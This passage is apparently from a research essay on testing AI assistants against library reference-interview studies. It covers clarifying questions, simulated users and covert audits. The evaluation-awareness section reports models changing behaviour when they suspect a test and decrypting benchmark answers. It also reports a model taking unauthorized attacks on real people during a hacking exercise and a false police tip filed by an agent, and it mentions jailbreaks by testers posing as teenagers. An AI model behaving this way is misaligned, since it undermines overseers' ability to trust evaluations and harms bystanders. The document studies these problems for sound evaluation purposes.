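The share of an assistant's questions that are unnecessary also depends on how many requests are incomplete. The trained version of Qwen asks a question in response to roughly 90 percent of incomplete requests and 5 percent of complete ones. If half of all requests are incomplete, about 95 percent of its opening questions go to users whose request needed one. If only a tenth are incomplete, the figure falls to about two-thirds. The version that was only instructed to ask does much worse, because it asks about complete and incomplete requests at nearly the same rate. With a tenth of requests incomplete, about nine in ten of its questions would go to users whose requests were already complete.

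The disagreement between Ross and Hauptman over how many library users conceal a need is also relevant to AI assistants. Zhang and colleagues judged that more than half of 5,000 real requests lacked critical information. But users may be happy to let the assistant choose some missing details, so the share of requests that call for a clarifying question is probably lower.

Asking a question can also do harm by changing the task. When Li and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra to ask about original requests that were already complete, its score on tasks such as sending an email or booking a stay fell from 58 to 47 percent. The simulated user answered with new constraints that the scoring did not recognize. A real person pressed for a preference might also make one up, and then get a result that fits that answer rather than what they originally wanted.

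### People with chatbots

In experiments with people, researchers don't have to simulate a user's wording. Andrew Bean and colleagues published a randomized study of medical advice in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (University of Oxford, 2026) called it the largest user study of its kind. The researchers and a group of doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a life-threatening brain hemorrhage (Reuters, 2026).

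Researchers asked around 1,300 people in the UK to identify the condition in a medical scenario and decide what to do, such as call their GP. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group could use anything else, such as an ordinary internet search. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The results below combine figures from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* and Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*.

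| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 95% | 56% |
| People using a model | under 35% | about 44% |
| People using other resources | chatbot users did no better | chatbot users did no better |

The design combines useful features of the library studies, since the researchers knew the need, as they do with a staged question, but untrained people chose how to word it. Testing the models alone would have greatly overstated how much they help the public.

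The two columns suggest different problems. For conditions, accuracy was at least 60 points lower in people's final answers than in the models' own. For actions, it was only about 12 points lower, but the models were right little more than half the time even with the whole scenario. Better interviewing could therefore have helped a great deal with identifying the condition. It could have helped only modestly with deciding what to do, which matters most to a patient, unless it also improved the models' judgment.

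Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall in diagnostic accuracy to the omission of symptoms, which is one likely cause. Someone with a sudden severe headache might mention the pain but not how quickly it began, so the chatbot would be responding to a description of a milder illness. But a user might also report everything and still get a poor reply, or pick the wrong condition from a reply that listed the right one among several. Researchers cannot separate these causes using the overall rates; they have to check in each conversation whether the user mentioned the decisive symptom and whether the chatbot then named the condition. The chatbot could fix an omission by asking a question, but a user who picks the wrong condition from a list needs a clearer answer.

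Clarifying questions can also make an answer seem better than it is. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that they can make people feel better understood and more willing to accept an answer that still has unresolved problems. Library users were likewise satisfied with wrong answers from polite staff. If a company added clarifying questions and checked only its ratings, it might see an improvement even if the answers were no better.

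### How far simulated users resemble people

Most of the other results in this section depend on simulated users, and researchers have begun to compare these with people. The comparisons often use τ-bench, in which a simulated customer talks to a service agent that has to follow company policy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users behaved more alike than the people did, gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. They also often rated the agent more favorably.

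*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents scored lower with simulated users than with real ones on hard tasks, and higher on moderately difficult tasks. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A single correction factor would therefore not make simulated scores match those from real users.

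In tests with hidden goals, the instructions may make the simulated user disclose too little. In *AcCoRD* (2026), for example, the simulated user reveals some preferences only in reply to a direct question, and a second model checks each reply for accidental disclosures. Strict rules make the test repeatable. But Nordlie's library users volunteered a change to their question as often as they made one in reply to the librarian. An assistant that asks nothing would learn more from them than from a simulated user told to withhold information, so it may do better in practice than its score suggests. An assistant that does ask questions could do worse with people who cannot answer them as readily as a model that has been given the full goal.

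*UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated user separately from the agent, which helps researchers discard conversations that the simulated user spoiled. But it measures only whether the simulated user follows its instructions, and one that follows them perfectly can still be unlike any real person. For now, simulated users are best suited to comparing assistants under identical conditions. Even then, a small difference between two assistants may only mean that one works better with that particular simulated user.

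### Which gaps the tests cover

These tests mostly cover vague requests, usually made by deleting something from a complete request. Some omissions are easy to see, as in "Help me work on this article". Others become apparent only once the work has begun, like the missing definition of "quick pit stops", or never do, like the constraints omitted in AM-Bench.

The complete requests in Ambig-SWE and in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 test partly cover the case in which the user's question is clear and right, because they show whether an assistant can accept a well-specified request as written. None of them comes from a user with an unstated purpose that would have allowed a better answer.

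These tests almost never include a clear request that rests on a wrong guess. About a fifth of the gaps in HiL-Bench are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south, but a careful reader can spot them. Deleting words from a good request cannot produce a case like the student who asks for *Time* when the article is in *Newsweek*. To test for that case, researchers would have to replace the right request with a plausible wrong one, as the Brigham Young committee did with its request for the *World Almanac*.

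## Covert tests of AI systems in public use

Most of the tests of hidden goals ran on models that researchers had set up for the purpose. But a person using ChatGPT at home is using a product in which the company has added its own instructions, filters and memory to the model. The model may also respond differently if it recognizes a test. Researchers who sent proxies to library desks had the same concern about staff, and one study measured the effect.

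### What librarians did when they knew

Weech and Goldhor (1982), in *Obtrusive versus Unobtrusive Evaluation of Reference Service in Five Illinois Public Libraries*, put the same list of 30 questions to library staff openly and covertly. Staff answered a larger share correctly when they knew they were being tested, and the difference was statistically significant at the 0.05 level. Childers, in his paper in Allen's collection, calls the difference "significant, albeit not large". He recalls the immense relief of researchers who had invested in covert testing and had until then relied on intuition that staff would behave differently if they knew about the test.

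The significance test implies a rough minimum for the gap. If each library received all 30 questions both ways, making 150 answers of each kind, and staff got about two-thirds right, two independent sets of answers would have to differ by about 11 percentage points to reach significance. Because the same questions were asked both ways, 7 points could have been enough if one answer in five changed between right and wrong.

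A gap of that size would raise a library's score from 55 percent to only 62 to 66 percent. But the study was a pilot, and Childers describes its five libraries as the best in Illinois, so their staff may have had less room to improve than most. Reactivity also matters less when the aim is to compare libraries, because an open test still ranks them correctly if staff at every library increase their effort by about the same amount.

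### How researchers detect suspicion in a model

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to read what the model writes, including its reasoning before it answers, and count the cases where it mentions a test. This misses any suspicion the model does not put into words. For its newest models, Anthropic has therefore also used interpretability tools, which read some of a model's internal activity.

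A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes the procedure. An investigator reviews each transcript with these tools, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 2 to 5 means the evidence of suspicion is weak or the suspicion is unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the suspicion to a concrete choice. The judge gave 6 or more to 43 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

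The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for the British government, reports a much higher figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 percent of cases in its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The two figures are compatible because the tests and the counting methods were different. AISI counted every case in which the model raised the possibility, while Anthropic counted only those in which a judge linked the suspicion to a choice the model made.

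AISI's figure is for a Claude model, but models from other companies also notice tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of American models within a few months. The finding came from a lab called Neo Research, and the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Kimi and DeepSeek models may have changed since the articles appeared in June.

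An AI system can recognize a test from several kinds of cue. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) mentions, in its advice to developers, that agents using software tools can notice when the tools return inconsistent results or data. The question itself may also be familiar. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of finding obscure information on the web, in which the model sometimes recognized the test and decrypted the answers. A librarian who remembered Hernon and McClure's questions from a journal would have had a similar advantage.

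### When suspicion changes behavior

A high rate of suspicion does not by itself make a test misleading. Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share *t* of test runs and a share *u* of real conversations, and that suspicion changes the rate of some behavior by *d* points. The test then misstates the real rate by

(*t* − *u*)*d*.

Even though the model suspects a test 96 percent of the time, the error is zero if *d* is zero or if the model is equally suspicious of its real users. But a model that suspects 40 percent of tests and no real conversations, and cheats 27 points less often when it is suspicious, will look about 11 points more honest than it is. This is the basis of cheema's main complaint about the Mythos 5.2 system card, which gives a figure for suspicion but little information about how far, or in which direction, suspicion changes the model's behavior.

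One way to estimate *d* is to tell a model that it is in a test and see whether its behavior changes. A second LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), did this with a task that contained a planted opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the task included a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measured agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the sentence and 7 percent with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 percent. The author did the work in a couple of days, used a single obvious trap, and calls the result very tentative.

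Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, got a different result from a similar intervention. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they studied long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation produced no significant change, but telling them what the evaluation was for did. Agents succeeded much more often when they were given the correct objective and much less often when they were given a wrong one.

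The two results may fit together, because peralice's sentence mentioned both a benchmark and what it measured. If so, the model's guess about what the examiner wants matters most. Such guesses could also affect tests of whether an assistant asks about an unstated goal. An assistant that guesses the test's purpose may ask more questions than it would ask a real user. If it thinks the test is about coding skill, it may go ahead without asking and look worse than it is.

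Hsu and Arnesen also compared tests with real use. All six models they studied succeeded less often in the tests than in comparable situations in production, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. The librarians in Illinois, by contrast, had done better when they knew about the test, so it is unsafe to assume that awareness of a test always improves performance. Which situations count as comparable is a matter of judgment, so part of the gap may exist only because the test situations were harder. The experiment with stated objectives does not have that weakness.

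A model's stated belief about a test can also be a poor explanation of its behavior. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The agents had real internet access, and Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. In one case it tried to attack uninvolved people through the software they maintained.

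In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran simulated versions of the exercise. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model says nothing in the test is real.

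Good behavior is harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they were aware of the test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that such awareness has already influenced alignment test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

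### Tests built from real conversations

One remedy is to take test items from real use. OpenAI says on its alignment blog that hand-written prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognizable as tests. Its paper *Predicting LLM Safety before Release by Simulating Deployment* instead uses people's conversations with a recently deployed model, with identifying details removed. The researchers keep the beginning of each conversation and have the unreleased model continue it. The share of replies with a given problem estimates how common that problem will be after release.

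The opening questions in such a test are as vague or mistaken as those of real users, but the log still doesn't record what the user needed. If the new model does what a good librarian would and asks a question where the old model answered, the user is no longer there to reply, so a simulated user has to take over. For an agent, the researchers also have to invent the results of any action that the old model did not take. Inconsistencies are likely to arise in these invented results.

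OpenAI has also built tests from its own failures. After incidents with a model designed for long-running tasks, the company paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into new evaluations. Improvement on those evaluations led to safer behavior once the model was back in production. Few tests have this kind of evidence behind them, because someone has to check later whether the scores predicted behavior in use. But a failure has to be noticed before it can become a test, and a wrong answer that a chatbot user accepts would not appear in an incident report.

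Researchers who write their own scenarios can check how realistic the scenarios are by mixing the resulting transcripts with records of real use and asking a model to sort them. When the scenarios were carefully built coding tasks, several leading models from 2025 sorted them barely better than chance. The check can reveal that a test is unrealistic, but passing it doesn't prove that a test is realistic, because a model that fails at sorting may still have noticed something while doing the task. The check is also harder to pass when a scenario rarely occurs in real life, such as an unguarded chance to do serious damage. It is easier to pass for tests of unstated goals, because people do type requests like "Help me work on this article".

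The AI counterpart of Weech and Goldhor's study is a comparison of a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in matching situations in production. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to track the difference. Outside evaluators generally can't make this comparison because, as OpenAI acknowledges, private conversations usually have to stay inside the company. They can study shared collections such as WildChat, but people who know that researchers will read their chats may not ask what they would ask in private.

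### Testing from an ordinary account

Outsiders can test AI systems by opening an account and asking questions. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published the results that October as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. The journalists judged about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent. Thirty-one percent had serious problems with sources, and 20 percent had major problems with accuracy. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers.

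The accounts were ordinary, but the questions were less so. Each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and broadcasters that normally blocked AI companies from their websites lifted the block for the test. The 45 percent figure is therefore best read as a measure of how assistants handled public broadcasters' journalism in mid-2025. The judges also worked for organizations that compete with the assistants for an audience, although they were well placed to notice when an assistant misquoted their own reporting.

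Newer audits have rated the assistants higher on factual accuracy. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff scored the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But chatbots repeatedly presented outdated figures and policies as current, and gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes a similar pattern of chatbots getting facts right but failing on context and judgment.

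A reference interview would prevent the mistake about the four nations. A user who asks about voter identification has no reason to mention living in Wales unless they already know that the rules differ. A librarian could ask where the user lives, and a chatbot could do the same or list the rules for each nation. Full Fact scored the missing caveat as a fault in the answer. Testers using a staged question would go further by giving the proxy a home address and checking whether the assistant found out where the proxy lived.

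Two outside tests used questions that contained a mistake. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes one by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, with mistakes taken from foreign propaganda. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught that error, and across the whole test the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claim.

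In a 2025 test by the British consumer organization Which?, AI tools had less success catching a mistake about money. Which? put 40 questions to six tools, whose overall scores ran from 55 percent for Meta AI to 71 percent for Perplexity. One question was how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000, though the limit on these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the rules. The wrong allowance may have been easier to miss than the propaganda claim because it was a detail in a request for something else, not the point of the question. Both mistakes were visible in the wording of the questions, unlike the wrong guess of the student who asks for *Time*.

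Other testers have varied who appears to be asking as well as the question. For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts as three fictional 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. When the assistant refused, they could often get an answer by saying it was for a friend or a presentation. They then sent 60 of their prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for software developers (API) and judged 53 percent of the 1,200 replies harmful. That percentage does not describe what a teenager would get from the app, because the API bypasses the account, the stated age and some of the product's safeguards. The conversations in the app are closer to a teenager's experience, but the researchers were looking for failures and kept prompting until they found some.

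Library researchers ran similar tests decades earlier with a different idea of success. In a review in Allen's collection, Childers mentions two. In each, a proxy took one alarming question to thirteen libraries. Robert Hauptman, the critic of the reference interview, asked for information on constructing a small explosive device, and Robert Dowd asked how to freebase cocaine. Childers classes both as tests of whether staff could handle a sensitive subject calmly and with apparent objectivity. A calm and helpful librarian passes by that standard, but the campaigners would have failed a chatbot for the same conduct. Nobody can score a test of this kind without first deciding what good service would be for that particular user.

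### Changing only who asks

Researchers can measure unequal treatment without judging the service's overall quality by keeping the question the same and varying only who asks it. Childers traces this idea in library research to a 1977 test by Kroll and Moren, whose proxies dressed to represent alternative cultures. E-mail later made such tests much easier, because the proxy needs only a name.

Pnina Shachaf and Sarah Horowitz sent requests to research libraries under names that suggested different ethnic and religious groups. Their paper *Are Virtual Reference Services Color Blind?* (2006) reported poorer service for the Arab and African American names. But *Service Equality in Virtual Reference* (2008), by Shachaf, Oltmann and Horowitz, found no significant differences between groups in the promptness, reliability or courtesy of answers to 676 online queries.

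The second study was too small to rule out a modest difference. With 676 queries split evenly between two groups and reply rates near 70 percent, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points either way, and it is wider with more groups. In *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (2019), Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos e-mailed simple requests for information to more than 19,000 American public offices, including libraries. Offices replied to 72 percent of the messages with white-sounding names and 68 percent of those with black-sounding names. A researcher would need roughly 2,000 messages per group to have a good chance of detecting a 4-point gap.

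Language models make such numbers easy to reach. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) compared how six models, acting as librarians, replied to users of different sex, ethnicity and university role. The researchers found no evidence that the models treated users differently by ethnicity, but they found that one model slightly stereotyped women. The models adjusted their formality and vocabulary to the user's role, much as a librarian might speak differently to a professor and a first-year student.

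An assistant that takes every question at face value can treat all users identically and still serve some of them worse. If one group tends to ask vaguer questions, because of language or unfamiliarity with the subject, the assistant will meet fewer of that group's needs. An audit that varies who is asking but keeps the wording identical cannot detect this. The τ-bench comparison with speakers in four countries came closer to detecting it, since real people chose their own words. Audits that state the user's identity in the prompt also leave out whatever a real assistant has inferred from months of earlier conversations.

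### A service that changes between visits

A library's staff and collection change little from month to month, but an AI company can replace the model behind an assistant overnight, without a new name and sometimes without an announcement. Anyone who tested ChatGPT in the last days of April 2025 may have measured the short-lived flattering version of GPT-4o. Testers therefore need to record the date and time of every question and the model name the product displays. Repeating some questions throughout the test, as Full Fact did, can show whether the service changed partway through.

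Answers also vary when nothing has changed, because models choose their words partly at random. If an assistant gives a harmful answer one time in ten, a tester who asks once has a 10 percent chance of seeing it, while one who asks 20 times has an 88 percent chance of seeing it at least once. For the same reason, a single screenshot of an alarming answer proves only that the answer is possible. Full Fact's title refers to answers that changed within days. By repeating its questions daily, the charity could find inconsistencies that one round would have missed, including a chatbot that abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

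An assistant with memory may connect every question asked from one account, and a person who asks about ISAs, voter identification and asylum support within an hour does not look like an ordinary user. Library proxies could avoid this problem by spreading out their visits. Using a fresh account for each question also avoids it, but removes the history that shapes the replies regular users get. Testers could build up accounts with realistic histories over several weeks, but this would make the test slower and the deception more elaborate.

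Short factual questions from an ordinary account probably give the model few clues that it is being tested, since millions of people type similar ones. Long agent tasks contain many more details that could reveal a test. Testers cannot read a consumer product's internal activity and often see only a summary of its reasoning, so they have to infer from the wording of their questions whether the test stayed covert.

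### Consent, contracts and bystanders

A covert test takes up the time of people who have not agreed to it. Libraries usually lost little time to these tests. At three to five minutes for each of its 390 inquiries, Hernon and McClure's study used between 20 and 33 hours of staff time, or about an hour per library, though real users may have waited behind the proxies. Childers wondered whether the results were shocking enough to justify the time spent.

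Librarians' jobs could also depend on the outcome. When Illinois State told staff about the coming study, it assured them that the results would not affect their annual evaluations. A few had reservations, which faded once they learned more. Three neighboring library systems around Washington, D.C., had each system's staff test another system, so everyone who was deceived worked for a system that was also deceiving others. When staff give this kind of general consent, the tests still mostly surprise them.

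Most of these objections don't apply to an AI assistant, because it has no colleagues to embarrass and no queue at the desk. Some still apply where people are involved in running the software. If a tester poses as a teenager in crisis, the conversation might set off an alert that a human reviewer has to read, taking time the reviewer could spend on a real case. Testers can reduce this risk by holding few such conversations and telling the company about them afterward.

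AI companies' terms of service are the greater obstacle for outside testers. They commonly forbid false registration details, automated questioning and attempts to get around safeguards, and a tester who poses as a 13-year-old may break several of these rules at once. In 2020 a federal court in Washington ruled that breaking a site's terms was not in itself a crime under the main US law on computer misuse. Researchers who wanted to use fictitious profiles to test job sites for discrimination had brought the case. A company can still close a tester's account or sue for breach of contract. The social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over how it had collected data for its research. A judge dismissed the case the following year, but a small group that is sued has to pay for lawyers even if the case is later dismissed.

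*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. If companies alone decided who was acting in good faith, they might be reluctant to approve their critics, so the paper proposes that independent reviewers help select researchers. The promise would also have to allow fictitious identities to cover audits that vary who appears to be asking and tests in which researchers pose as teenagers.

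A test can harm people who have nothing to do with it once the assistant is able to act. A false story can waste an hour of a librarian's time, but it can lead an agent to send messages, fill in forms and change files. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders that July. The tip ended up in spam. The police called the two-month delay before Anthropic detected and reported it "unacceptable", and the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

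AISI responded similarly to its own incident. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest hacking tests, then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. An imitation internet protects bystanders but gives the model more chances to notice that it is being tested, so the results may be less trustworthy.

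Tests of whether an assistant finds out what a user needs can mostly avoid this conflict, because they mainly examine the conversation before the assistant acts. A tester can have an agent draft an e-mail without sending it, or stop the agent at the last step of a booking. If the action has to be real, the agent can send its message to another member of the research team who has an ordinary address and has agreed to receive whatever the agent sends.

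## A test design for AI assistants, with worked numbers

To estimate how often an AI assistant gives people what they need, a tester has to measure its success separately on complete requests and on requests that hide a need, and find out how common each kind is. The procedure proposed below draws on the library studies and the AI tests, and nobody seems to have run all of it.

Huang and colleagues come closest with AM-Bench, which compares complete and incomplete versions of the same tasks. Agents succeeded in 76.5 percent of runs on the complete versions and in 0 to 34 percent on the incomplete ones, depending on what was missing. The two models that scored best on complete requests came fourth and last of five on incomplete ones. A company that chose a model by its results on complete requests could therefore choose badly if its customers write incomplete ones. But the researchers created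 the gaps themselves, so AM-Bench can't measure how often real users leave them. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) borrows more directly from librarians, using the reference interview as a model for software that asks people what they want in their feeds.

### Finding out what people needed

The tester starts with a random sample of real conversations, grouped by type, such as factual questions, advice, writing and coding. Whitlatch called in 1989 for library tests that represent every type of question users bring, and a test of an assistant whose users mostly want help with writing should likewise represent what they ask for. Whole conversations are a better unit than single messages, because people often add to a request as they go. For this reason, *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) measures where in a conversation users state the parts of their request.

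The sample should include requests that the assistant cannot satisfy. In his paper in Allen's collection, Childers pointed out that a test limited to questions the library can answer measures the librarians' skill, but not the library's capacity to serve the people who come in. When a request is impossible, the assistant should say so and suggest where else to go.

Logs don't record what users needed, so the tester then interviews some of the people who wrote the requests, ideally within a day or two. A company can invite its own users. Outsiders can recruit volunteers, much as Childers did in Memphis in 1984, when each member of a library staff committee found a friend who didn't use the library and had their own question. One friend wanted a recipe for Mississippi mud cake, looked under "cake" in the catalog, and left determined never to try the library again.

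A request has a gap if it leaves out something that changes the right answer, or if the user would have asked for something else had they known what the assistant knows. *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) gives some idea of what the interviews might find. Its participants stated their intention as well as typing a prompt, and the opening prompt did not match the stated intention in about a quarter of conversations. Some mismatches were probably harmless, since a programmer who wants to understand an error may be happy with corrected code.

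### Writing the scenarios

Each interview that reveals a gap can become one scenario. An invented example shows what the tester writes down:

- **Opening question:** How do I turn a PDF into a Word document?
- **Withheld need:** The user has to fill in and sign a rental form and return it tonight.
- **What the proxy reveals:** The proxy mentions the form if the assistant asks what the document is or what the user wants to do with it, and the deadline if the assistant asks about time or suggests something slow.
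- **Acceptable end state:** The user knows how to type into the PDF, sign it and send it back.

This request is clear but rests on a wrong guess. To create a vague request, the tester can instead delete details from a complete one, as Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They split a full description of an image into details, weight each by importance, and remove some before writing the request. The simulated user answers only what the assistant asks. The score is the total weight of the hidden details that the assistant recovers, divided by the total weight of all the hidden details. For example, suppose someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalog, and the hidden details are the wood of the table, with a weight of 0.9, and the food, with a weight of 0.3. An assistant that learns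 only about the food scores 0.3 / 1.2, or 0.25.

An assistant trained on this score also did better with people. In 456 sessions with 76 participants, it helped them match a reference image more closely while asking fewer questions. But the participants could look at the image, which let them answer more precisely than someone still working out what they want.

The tester also needs controls. In one, the user's opening question is complete. She says that she has lost the original of her résumé and wants to convert the PDF to Word so that she can edit the text. In another, the opening question is identical to the one in the rental scenario, but the user does need the conversion. An assistant can't tell this user from the one in the rental scenario by the wording, so it is reasonable to ask both about their purpose. An assistant can also serve both without asking, by explaining the conversion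 and adding that anyone who only has to fill in a form can type straight into the PDF.

### Running and judging the conversations

Simulated users can hold most of the conversations if people hold some of the same ones as a check. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, the most humanlike simulated user scored 76 out of 100 for resemblance to people, whereas separate groups of people scored about 93 when compared with one another. A good average can hide conversations in which the simulated user pursued the wrong goal, so *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares simulated users with 351 real sessions both one by one and in aggregate. The paper tested its measures by deliberately spoiling simulated sessions in ten ways, and the measures detected all ten.

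The instructions to a simulated user matter as much as the choice of model. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a model takes over from the user in a real session. The model may share only what that user would have reason to share, and must avoid hinting at the behavior being tested.

Testers should run the conversations through ordinary accounts. Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both their chat pages and their APIs (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026). Accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the APIs. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. A copy of the product built through the API is no substitute if the tester doesn't know the product's hidden instructions (*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots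 for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, 2025).

A fixed correction for the difference between API and chat results would not work, because the direction of the difference depends on the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and similar behavior from GPT-4o through the API as in the chat product, but somewhat less from GPT-5 through the API. One API model's behavior also reversed between tests two months apart, so testers comparing two assistants should run both in the same week.

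Wang and colleagues turned off memory and opened a fresh browser session for every prompt. The tester should also repeat some scenarios on accounts with a history, since an assistant with a record of the user's apartment search might infer what the PDF is for.

Judges then read the conversations twice. On the first reading, they don't know the user's need or which assistant they are judging, and they mark every question, stated assumption and closing check. On the second, they see the scenario and decide whether the user reached the acceptable end state. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) used similar precautions, hiding the source of each answer and shuffling the order.

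Each conversation should have two judges. The two human graders in Kirgis and colleagues' study agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41), though they were rating how strongly each behavior appeared, which is harder to agree on than whether someone can now return a form. Judges also have to score whether the answer meets the user's need rather than whether it fulfills the request. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) rates from 0 to 3 how far an answer advances the user's stated goal. A clear guide to converting PDFs would earn a 3 but still leave the renter with the wrong kind of file.

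### Five separate scores

| Score | Conversations included | What the judges count |
|---|---|---|
| Face-value rate | Those with a gap | The assistant answers the opening question without asking about the need, stating an assumption or covering another reading |
| Reach rate | Those with a gap | By the end, the assistant has learned the need or its answer covers it |
| Success once reached | Those in which it reached the need | The user gets to the acceptable end state |
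| Needless-question rate | Controls with a complete opening question | The assistant asks something that the request already answers or that could not change the result |
| Closing-check rate | All | The assistant asks whether the user got what they needed |

The first two rates need not add up to 100 percent. An assistant may ask several questions and still miss the need, or ask none and learn it because the user volunteers it.

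An assistant that writes "I'm assuming you want to edit the text" has not taken the question at face value, because the user can object. The proxy answers as the interviewed person would have, and if that answer corrects the assumption, the assistant has reached the need. An assistant that states its assumption only after sending an e-mail or deleting a file gets no credit. Covering two readings counts as reaching the need if one is right and the user can tell which applies.

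To identify needless questions, the tester can use the labels from *LHAW*, which also has labels for repeated questions and for cases in which three or more questions bring little improvement. The closing check should not count toward the success score, because it is useful only if the assistant acts on a "no".

### From the scores to one number

Let *g* be the share of real requests that have a gap, and *r* the rate at which the assistant reaches the need behind them. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the success rates when there is no gap, when the assistant reaches the need, and when it misses it. (Some of these letters meant other things in the formula for staged questions.) Then

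overall success = (1 − *g*) × *a* + *g* × [*r* × *b* + (1 − *r*) × *c*].

Take the invented values *g* = 0.3, *a* = 0.9, *r* = 0.5, *b* = 0.85 and *c* = 0.1. The assistant succeeds on 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.475 of the requests with a gap, and overall success is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.475 = 0.77.

A test that used only complete questions would give 0.90. Under the formula, raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 4.5 points to overall success, raising *a* to 0.95 adds 3.5, and raising *b* to 0.95 adds 1.5.

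The result depends heavily on *g*. Suppose a second assistant asks more questions and reaches 80 percent of hidden needs, but succeeds on only 86 percent of requests without a gap, because some users lose patience or make up a preference when pressed for one. Its *b* and *c* match the first assistant's.

| Share of requests with a gap (*g*) | First assistant | Rival that asks more |
|---|---|---|
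| 0 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

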